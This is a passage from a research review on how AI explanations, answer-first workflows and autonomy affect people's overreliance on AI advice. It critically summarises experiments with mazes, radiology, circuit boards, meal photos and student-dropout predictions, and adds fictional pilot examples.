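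Bansal and colleagues therefore chose material on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books on Amazon, was positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly. In the third, participants answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI scored 65% on these, and people alone had scored 67% in a pilot. Participants either worked without the AI, saw its answer and confidence, or saw an explanation as well, with about 100 people in each condition. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences, written by a person. Participants earned more for accuracy and learned after each item whether they had been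 right.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, people and the AI together also did better than either alone, and explanations did not reliably improve the score.

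On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, opposite effects that the averages hid. On the Amazon reviews, when the AI was wrong, people did about 5% better with the explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes without help and learned from them to rely on the AI less.

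*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of how one explanation can have both effects. A film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies it as positive and highlights the opening. The highlighted words appear in the review and support the answer, so they give the reader a reason to agree without reading on. Highlights for a correct answer would look much the same. Participants' comments suggest that some used highlights this way. Bansal and colleagues classified comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations, of whom 29 said they used them to read faster and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

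Improving the highlights didn't solve the problem. Participants found highlights chosen by a person more useful than those chosen by an algorithm, but they were no more accurate with them. Also highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer seemed to make participants less likely to follow wrong answers in a pilot, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the main study.

### What a check costs

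Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm. This is the same technique as in the film review, but here the highlighted sentence is enough to verify the answer.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The claim that explanations help when they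 let people verify the answer is also close to a truism. It becomes more informative as a claim about how much effort checking takes, because experimenters can vary that effort and measure the effect.

Let s be the time it takes to judge a case from scratch, v the time it takes to check the explanation, and q the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Someone who checks every explanation, and starts again only when the check fails, spends v + qs on the average case. This is quicker than doing every case from scratch if

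v < (1 − q) × s.

The officer needs nine minutes to judge a record properly. If the system is wrong about one student in five, a check has to take less than 7.2 minutes to save her any time. A one-minute check would cut the work on forty records from six hours to just under two. These figures assume that the check reveals every error. She can also accept all forty names without checking, which takes no time. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the benefit of catching it, outweighs the effort.

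Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this kind of reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit in 80% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

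The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50) but had no clear effect in the two smaller sizes. Small mazes are quick to solve, so the path saves little work. When participants read the same path as a list of words ("left, up, right" and so on), they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw the path turn blue where it had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

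Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people overrely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking its advice against the benefit. Designs that make people answer before they see the advice may reduce overreliance by making blind acceptance take more effort. The experiments support this account well for mazes, but they made checking unusually easy because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Software that can turn the path blue where it hits a wall has already found the mistake, so it could withdraw the answer instead.

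### A maze, a scan and a forecast

The maze suits the argument almost perfectly because following a route is much quicker than finding one, and anybody can see whether it crosses a wall. A valid path proves that the suggested exit is right, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because another route might lead there. To find out, the person has to solve the maze herself.

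A small change to the question could remove most of the benefit. Suppose someone must choose the nearest of three exits, and the AI draws a route to one of them. The route may be valid, but it doesn't show that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. They haven't tested the prediction, and the person would still have to trust that each route is the shortest.

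Highlights on a medical image let a radiologist partly check an AI's diagnosis. If the AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, she has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. If it highlights a shadow inside the lung, she knows where to look, but she must still use her training to judge whether the shadow is a tumour, and she may remain unsure. Highlights also do little to help her find a tumour that the AI has missed.

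Errors are hardest to catch when the AI is making a forecast. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical data, for which the AI gives the same favourable advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation of the data could have helped a loan officer tell them apart, yet under the usual definition, following the advice is appropriate for the first and overreliance for the second. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. This judges the officer more fairly, but it requires an estimate of how well she and the AI each do on cases of that kind.

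If the 70% for student 17 is well calibrated, about three in ten students with that score will stay, and the explanation can't show which ones. The officer can still check whether the assignments are really missing, and whether something missing from the model's data, such as a hospital stay, should change the forecast. An explanation of a forecast can therefore help her catch errors in the facts and how the model uses them, but she can't use it to determine whether a particular student will stay.

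### Factory workers and radiologists

Two experiments with professionals show how much being able to check the AI's output matters. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. About half of each group saw only the AI's score from 0 to 100. The others also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the picture that counted most towards the score.

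Only 14% of the pictures showed a defect or lesion, so someone who passed every picture would have been right 86% of the time. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases found and the share of sound cases passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
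| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both groups were more accurate with the heatmap, and neither took longer. On average, they scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. But only the factory workers got better at catching the AI's errors. The radiologists accepted more of its correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues' participants had done. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right and they had been rejecting many of its correct predictions.

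The published accuracies imply that each AI made only five mistakes, so the error-catching figures in the last row of the table are based on five circuit boards and five X-rays. They call for some caution, and the radiologists' drop of seven points could be due to chance.

Workers in the factory could check the heatmap because they had a picture of a faultless board beside the one under inspection. The heatmap pointed to a particular spot, which they could compare in the two pictures, and a missing component is visible to anyone who looks in the right place. The workers also knew the products and had 13.8 years of experience on average, but experience may have mattered less than the pictures. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with laypeople recruited online, the heatmap improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

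The heatmap showed the radiologists where to look, but they had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison, and a lesion can be small and hard to distinguish from normal tissue. The officer has a similar problem when she reads that a drop in log-ins added 20 points. Seeing the student's log-ins beside those of others on the course would help, because she might then notice that the whole class stopped logging in during a reading week.

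### When the pair beats the better of the two

These are single experiments, and *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows that such gains are unusual. The meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which is close to the d used above but corrects for small samples.

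| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the pair was less accurate than the better of the two alone. Synergy, where the pair beats both, appeared when people were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%, more than either alone.

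Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. This fits the argument about verification, since someone who knows birds can check a suggested species against the picture. Guo and colleagues found a simpler reason for fake hotel reviews, which is that a person can add little when the AI is much better at the task.

On average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. The result for explanations agrees with Haag's finding that they add very little to accuracy. But results varied enormously between experiments, and the average combines explanations people could check with ones they couldn't, so we can't tell from it what effect the checkable ones have.

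Applying the results to 2026 also calls for caution. About 85% of the effects came from choices between fixed options, where the average effect was −0.27. The average was 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 34 effects (interval −0.09 to 0.48). AI systems now outperform people at more tasks than they did in 2023, so more decisions fall into the group in which human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

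### Explanations with and without feedback

People may need practice before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In most experiments they get little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed Vaccaro and colleagues' studies and found that the typical one had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 publications included conditions with outcome feedback, which means telling the person after each case what the right answer was. (In a few conditions, feedback came only after every 30 cases.)

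When people had explanations but no feedback, average synergy was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11, 148 effects). When they had both, it was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48, 24 effects). The estimated difference is 0.60, with a 97% probability of being above zero. When people had no explanations, feedback was not clearly related to synergy.

The data don't establish Berger and colleagues' inference that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it is uncertain whether that group had any synergy. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways that raised synergy.

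Bansal and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen. They supply three of the seven tasks in the group with explanations and feedback. Bansal and colleagues also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which leaves more room for synergy, and participants working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone even without explanations. The good results in that group therefore can't all be due to explanations. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, such as whether people or the AI were better, the direction of the results stayed the same. With so few studies, though, such adjustments can't remove every difference.

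In one study in the group, Alufaisan and colleagues gave both explanations and feedback to people predicting whether offenders would reoffend, but Fok and Weld list the study among the results without synergy. Reoffending depends partly on chance, so learning the outcome of one case may tell a person little about the quality of the advice.

The re-analysis does justify the narrower conclusion that explanations have mostly failed when people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. We therefore can't infer from the poor average that explanations would fail with practised users. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and then compare their decisions on later cases.

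The university can't wait for that experiment, but it can easily act on the possibility. Feedback on current students arrives months late, and the officer's own help distorts it. If student 17 gets tutoring and stays, nobody knows whether the flag was wrong or the tutoring worked. To avoid the delay, the officer could use the system's output and explanation to judge 50 past students from their records, learning the outcome after each. She should also see whether the facts in the explanation were correct, because an unlucky outcome doesn't mean the advice was bad.

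### Wrong reasons and fluent text

An explanation can be wrong in two ways. It can be false about the case, for example by listing an assignment as missing when the student handed it in. It can also be unfaithful, misdescribing how the system reached its output. Either error can occur without the other. For example, if a model relies on an incorrect record, a faithful explanation will repeat the record's error.

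A recommendation can be right even when the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose the system recommends tutoring for a student because she missed two assignments. She actually handed both in, but she failed them and has asked a lecturer for help. An officer who notices the false reason and takes her off the list makes the wrong decision. Fok and Weld point out that even a more careful person saves no time here, because that person must now judge the case from scratch. The sensible rule is to check the student's record when a reason is false, rather than reject the recommendation on that basis alone.

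People respond to reasons separately from answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. Three chatbots gave advice on each. The first recommended what the person's values favoured, but for reasons that appealed to the competing value. The second reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the other option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

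Participants picked the second chatbot as the one they would ask for advice 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the first and eight more than the third. Many apparently cared more about familiar reasons than about the recommendation. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have actually wanted the "opposite" decision. The dilemmas also had no right answers, and the experiment measured preferences, not the ability to catch errors. Still, the result suggests a danger for systems that adapt their reasons to the user. An officer who believes in giving first-generation students extra help may look less critically at a wrong flag if the explanation appeals to that belief.

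The reasons a language model gives may well be unfaithful, but Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. People, too, often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, and the argument can still be sound. If a language model recommends tutoring and links to two missing assignments, the officer can use the links to check the recommendation even if the model reached it some other way. Faithfulness matters more to someone who must predict how the system will behave in other cases, such as an engineer who wants to know whether it relies on postal codes.

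Links aren't enough if the explanation leaves something out. Every highlighted word did appear in the film review, but the answer was still wrong. Similarly, a language model could cite two missing assignments but omit the lecturer's note granting an extension. The officer therefore also needs the strongest evidence against the recommendation and a way to search the record for anything missing from both sides.

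Fluent explanations can also make errors harder to catch. The LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment resemble a language model's explanations more than highlighted words do, because people had written a short, plausible argument for each wrong answer. Participants did worse on the questions the AI got wrong when they read these arguments. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results with written paths suggest that even accurate text may not help if checking it takes too much work. Neither experiment used explanations written by a language model, so it is unclear how far the effects apply to the systems of 2026. The results still give designers a practical reason to replace a paragraph with a link, a highlighted entry or a side-by-side comparison wherever one of these would settle the point.

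### Testing whether people can check

Before the university puts an explanation on the officer's screen, it can spend an afternoon testing whether a typical user, given only the explanation and the case, can tell a planted error from a correct output. This test measures only whether the explanation helps users recognise errors. The earlier test with planted errors measures whether the officer stops mistakes in her ordinary work, where she can also fail because of a badly placed button.

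1. **Choose 40 past records.** Leave the output correct for 20 and plant an error in the other 20, of a kind that the system has made before. Since a student's future depends partly on chance, the errors should be ones that a reader could in principle detect, such as another student's log-ins in the record or a rule that doesn't apply.
2. **Let the system explain its own mistakes.** An evaluator who writes the explanations for the planted errors may make them too easy to see through. A language model should get the wrong output and the same instructions as usual, because it may then produce a persuasive defence.
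3. **Divide the users at random.** One group sees the record and the output, and each of the others sees one kind of explanation as well. Everyone has as much time per case as in the real job and says whether the output is right.
4. **Count both kinds of mistake.** As in the earlier test, these are missed errors and correct outputs that users reject.

Suppose ten people test each version, with these average results (the figures are fictional):

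| What users see | Planted errors spotted, of 20 | Correct outputs rejected, of 20 | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and output | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| The same with feature weights | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| The same with reasons linked to the record | 14 | 4 | 70 |

With feature weights, people work faster and reject fewer correct outputs, but they also miss three more errors. They agree with the AI more often but are no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With linked reasons, they spot five more errors and reject no more correct outputs, so this explanation helps them check. Groups of ten can reveal only large differences, but a small improvement would hardly justify the extra reading.

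The evaluator should add a few correct recommendations with false reasons and count them separately. Users do well on these if they notice the false reason and keep the recommendation. If they reject the recommendation, they need training more than they need a different explanation.

A failure in this test is more informative than a success. Half of the outputs are wrong and the users know they are looking for mistakes, so people who can't find them here are unlikely to find them in ordinary work, when one offer in twenty is wrong. An explanation that passes still needs to be tested in the officer's ordinary work, where she must first decide that a record is worth opening.

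## Choosing who answers first

Even an explanation that is easy to check won't help an officer if she accepts the system's answer before reading the explanation. The university can try to prevent this by changing when she sees the answer, without changing what the system is allowed to do.

### Four workflows with the same autonomy

In a one-step workflow, the officer sees the AI's answer at once. In a two-step workflow, she gives her own answer first, then sees the AI's and can revise hers. The university could also show the AI's answer only on request, or after a delay.

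| Workflow | What happens with student 17 | How it might change reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI first (one-step) | The record opens with "70% risk, tutoring" already on the screen. | The officer may look only for facts that fit the answer. |
| Person first (two-step) | She reads the record and enters her answer, then sees the system's and keeps or changes hers. | She has a view to compare with the advice, but may defend it too stubbornly or give it up too easily. |
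| On request | She sees the answer only if she clicks for it. | She may read advice she asked for more carefully, but may not ask when she is confidently wrong. |
| After a delay | The answer appears after 30 seconds. | She may form an opinion while she waits, or read her e-mail. |

In all four, the system can only recommend, and the officer decides. They differ in how far she has formed her own judgement when she sees the recommendation. If she sees it first, she risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. If she answers first, her own answer can become the anchor, which protects her from bad advice but also makes good advice less useful.

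Answering first also takes time that a quick check of the explanation could have saved, because the officer has to judge every record from scratch, even when she turns out to agree with the system.

### The case for cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. If so, better explanations will help only if something makes people read them.

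The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

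| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion, including the replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient, but the drop from 30% to 26% for the whole decision was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

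Overall accuracy barely changed because people also made less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. If w is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the gain and the loss balance when

w × 19 = (1 − w) × 5,

which gives a w of about 0.21. At these rates, forcing raises total accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. With a more accurate AI, it pays only if accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

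Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off, because people did best when the AI was wrong with the systems they trusted and liked least. People might also have trusted those systems less, with good reason, because they noticed the AI's mistakes.

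The measured benefit was larger among people who enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of that enjoyment. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, only the higher-scoring half became significantly more accurate on the whole decision. But a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ. The higher-scoring half also overrelied on the AI more to begin with, so it had more room to improve.

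### What people do with their first answer

A two-step workflow can reduce overreliance only if people keep their correct answers when the AI disagrees, and it can improve decisions only if they give up incorrect ones. Experiments differ greatly in how often people change their answers.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that professionals who answered before seeing an AI's output rarely changed their answers afterwards. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. A real AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above, with no further explanation. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight answered first. Those eight later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, revising about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with the AI.

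Radiologists who saw the AI's output first marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The gap was 11 percentage points for noncritical findings but only two for those that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully when an animal's life was at stake.

It is harder to tell which workflow led to better diagnoses. Accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first, but only about 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked everything absent would have scored about 93%. The clearest comparison is on findings where experts usually agree. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's answer first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. This fits the expected effect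 of cognitive forcing, but with so few radiologists, the four-point gain could easily be due to chance.

Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups spent about 190 seconds per image. Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who didn't, though this difference too could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a case they have just finished, so they disregard advice that arrives afterwards.

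Laypeople were much readier to change their answers in Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*. In this study, 108 people chose 20 times which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of support:

- a written explanation;
- labels on the foods in the picture;
- confidence levels for the AI and the participant;
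- a request to rate both confidence levels themselves;
- questions written by the AI;
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past results.

Participants gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. So when the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about as often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, well below the AI's 78%. Since everyone answered first, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse if they had seen the AI's answer immediately.

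It also gives little evidence about which support is best, because only 18 users tried each kind, enough to detect only very large effects. Average trust fell in all six groups, but the drop was significant in only one. The paper's table attributes that drop to the chart, but its text attributes it to the AI's questions.

Medical researchers have also tried the two-step workflow with language models. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 53 doctors suggestions from GPT-5 after they had made their own diagnoses, and gave 44 others no AI help. Doctors corrected their mistake in 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. One of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the right first answers, including those that GPT-5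 confirmed, so this result may overstate how well the doctors resisted bad advice.

The same trial points to a weakness of answering first. Doctors who expected AI help included the right diagnosis in their first answers 25% of the time, while doctors without AI did so 37% of the time. The groups may have differed by chance, or people may try less hard when they know they can revise. If people do try less hard, their first answers don't show what they would have decided alone, and answering first doesn't guarantee independent thought.

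In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked on written cases with a customised GPT-4. They scored 85% when they consulted it first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 percentage points higher when they consulted the AI first. The developers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer still influenced its analysis. When the person answers first, their answer can therefore anchor the AI's. Software can avoid this by saving the AI's answer before the model receives the person's.

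### When answering first increased overreliance

The experiment closest to the officer's job found the opposite of what cognitive forcing predicts. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student-support office. Each participant saw the records of 15 real students, including grades, exams, family background and fees, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was correct for 11 of the 15. About half the participants answered before the AI did. In each workflow, about half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts in the record that best fitted the AI's prediction. This made four groups of 72 to 78 people.

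Participants who answered first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions. Their estimated odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times those of people who saw the AI's answer at once, according to the statistical model. For example, if people who saw the answer at once accepted half of the wrong predictions, those who answered first would accept about 61%. Explanations did not significantly affect overreliance, whether or not people answered first. People who answered first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's, so there was no synergy.

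Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's assessment of it, but the experiment didn't test this. The result is also based on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, so other records might have given a different result.

Reported trust depended on the combination of workflow and explanation. The means are on a five-point scale:

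| | One-step | Two-step | Change from answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 | −0.05 |
| With explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 | +0.25 |
| Change from adding an explanation | −0.16 | +0.14 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 0.14 − (−0.16) = 0.30, which is almost half of the standard deviation of 0.63. Averaged over the workflows, explanations changed trust by only −0.01, so an analysis that ignored the workflow would suggest they had no effect. The interaction is statistically significant, but given the published spreads, the separate changes of −0.16 and +0.14 are compatible with zero. The evidence that the effect of explanations differs between workflows is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lower trust in one or raise it in the other.

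A designer can also infer little about behaviour from this change in trust. Trust and agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If a university chose the two-step workflow with explanations because it produced the highest trust, people would accept more wrong predictions.

### What could reconcile the studies

Earlier comparisons with laypeople are also inconclusive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved performance, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal and mention another experiment that found no difference. The three main comparisons also differ from one another in several ways.

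| | Buçinca and colleagues | Fogliato and colleagues | Spillner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose from about ten ingredients | Mark findings present or absent | Predict graduation or dropout |
| Participants | Laypeople | Specialists | Laypeople |
| Accuracy of the AI | 75% | 94% | 73% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 42% | Not reported | 67% |
| Reward for accuracy | Bonus for the best in each batch | None described | None |
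| Acceptance of wrong advice | Fell with forcing | Probably fell slightly | Rose |

The **task** could matter because it determines what extra thought can reveal. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could compare the list with the photograph and see what was missing. In contrast, thinking longer can't reveal for certain whether a student will drop out. Specialists may also keep their answers because they trust their own judgement, whereas laypeople may see a disagreement as evidence that they are wrong.

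**Simulated explanations** differ in the same respect. Spillner and colleagues' software selected only facts that supported the prediction, even when it was wrong. This could explain why explanations didn't help, but not why answering first did harm, because overreliance also rose without explanations.

The **AI's accuracy relative to the person's** affects how sensible it is to switch to the AI's answer. A person who is right 42% of the time has good reason to follow an AI that is right 75% of the time. The choice is much closer when the person is right 67% of the time and the AI 73%. But we would then expect more switching in the meal experiment, so relative accuracy doesn't explain the results by itself.

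The definition of overreliance can considerably change the size of an effect. In the diabetes study, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 358 of 486 cases (74%), but the rate is 46% if only those who started with the right answer are counted. However, Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues both counted any agreement with a wrong output, so a difference in definition can't explain why their results point in opposite directions.

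**Incentives** are the one explanation on this list that researchers have tested directly as a cause of overreliance. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, a reward scheme designed to reduce overreliance did so significantly. Overreliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a larger bonus for solving mazes. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone a flat £3, so their participants had little financial reason to examine a disagreement. These results show that rewards affect overreliance, but an experiment would have to vary both rewards and workflow to find out whether rewards also determine which workflow works better.

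### Picking a workflow

The evidence doesn't justify making people answer first everywhere. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

1. **Check whether there is time for an independent answer.** If the officer has one hour for forty records, a compulsory first answer will be a guess. She could answer first only for the few students about whom the system is least confident, an approach that Spillner and colleagues also suggest studying.
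2. **Compare the two kinds of mistake.** If the AI is usually right and a wrong output does little harm, start with the AI first. If a wrong output could cost a student her financial aid, try answering first.
3. **Consider the lighter options.** Advice on request suits officers who know when they need help. A delay makes sense only if the officer has the record in front of her while she waits.
4. **Run a pilot on past records.** Assign officers at random to the workflows and to a small group without AI. Use the explanation that the real system will show, because its effect may depend on the workflow.

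Suppose twenty officers each judge 20 past records, ten officers with each workflow. The system is right about 160 of the 200 records in each group. (These figures are fictional.)

| | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 26 | 18 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 160 | 8 | 16 |
| Right final answers, of 200 | 166 | 166 |
| Minutes per record | 4 | 10 |

Having a person answer before the AI prevents eight mistakes, causes eight others and takes six more minutes per record. For tutoring offers, the university should keep having the AI answer first. For decisions to withdraw aid, the extra time may be worthwhile, but the university should repeat the pilot with more records, because a difference of eight in 40 could be due to chance.

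Some results should lead the designer to change the workflow even if total accuracy is high. The cut-offs used below, one in ten and five points, are judgements rather than established limits.

| Pilot result | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer first accept at least as many wrong outputs as those who see the AI first | The extra step doesn't protect them | Return to the AI first |
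| They change fewer than one in ten answers that the AI disputes, although the AI is usually right about these | The advice comes too late to matter | Show the AI first, or ask for a reason when they reject its answer |
| Their first answers are at least five points less accurate than those of the group without AI | They aren't trying hard at the first step | Require a first answer in fewer cases |
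| They switch to wrong answers as readily as to right ones | They can't tell good advice from bad | Replace the explanation before changing the order again |
| People with advice on request ask for it in fewer cases than they get wrong alone | They must be missing some of their own mistakes | Show the advice automatically in high-risk cases |
| A delay doesn't reduce acceptance of wrong outputs | They aren't using the wait to think | Remove the delay |

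It is practical for a person to answer first when a language model gives one piece of advice, as in the medical trials, but not at every step of an agent's work. At most, the officer could record her own judgment on a few consequential decisions, such as whether a student should lose aid, before seeing the agent's recommendation.

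## Varying explanation and autonomy together

Most experiments on explanations use an AI that can only recommend, and most experiments on automation do not vary the explanation. A university may want its early-warning system to send tutoring offers unless the officer stops them. To make that decision, it needs evidence about the combined effect of explanation and autonomy. It may well argue that the change is safe because the officer will see the reason for every offer and can cancel the bad ones.

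Testing that argument requires at least four versions of the system: one that waits for approval and one that acts unless stopped, each with and without explanations. Comparing all four shows whether explanations and autonomy interact. The university's argument depends on comparing the version that explains an offer and sends it unless stopped with the version that waits for approval without explaining. If officers stop as many errors with the first as with the second, explanations could replace some of their control. Few experiments come close to this four-version design.

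### Three explanations at two levels of autonomy

Wang, Yuan and Rau (2024) varied both explanation strategy and AI autonomy in one experiment. Forty-eight people played together with an AI agent in a modified game of Mahjong, in which players collect sets of matching tiles. Each of three groups received one type of explanation (global, deductive or contrastive), and everyone played with both a low-autonomy and a high-autonomy version of the agent.

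| Version | Rated highest or higher | Rated lowest or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanations | Understandability | Mental workload |
| Contrastive explanations | Mental workload, perceived competence, affect-based trust, social presence | – |
| Deductive explanations | – | Social presence |
| High autonomy, compared with low | Faith in the agent, social presence | Mental workload, fluency of the interaction |

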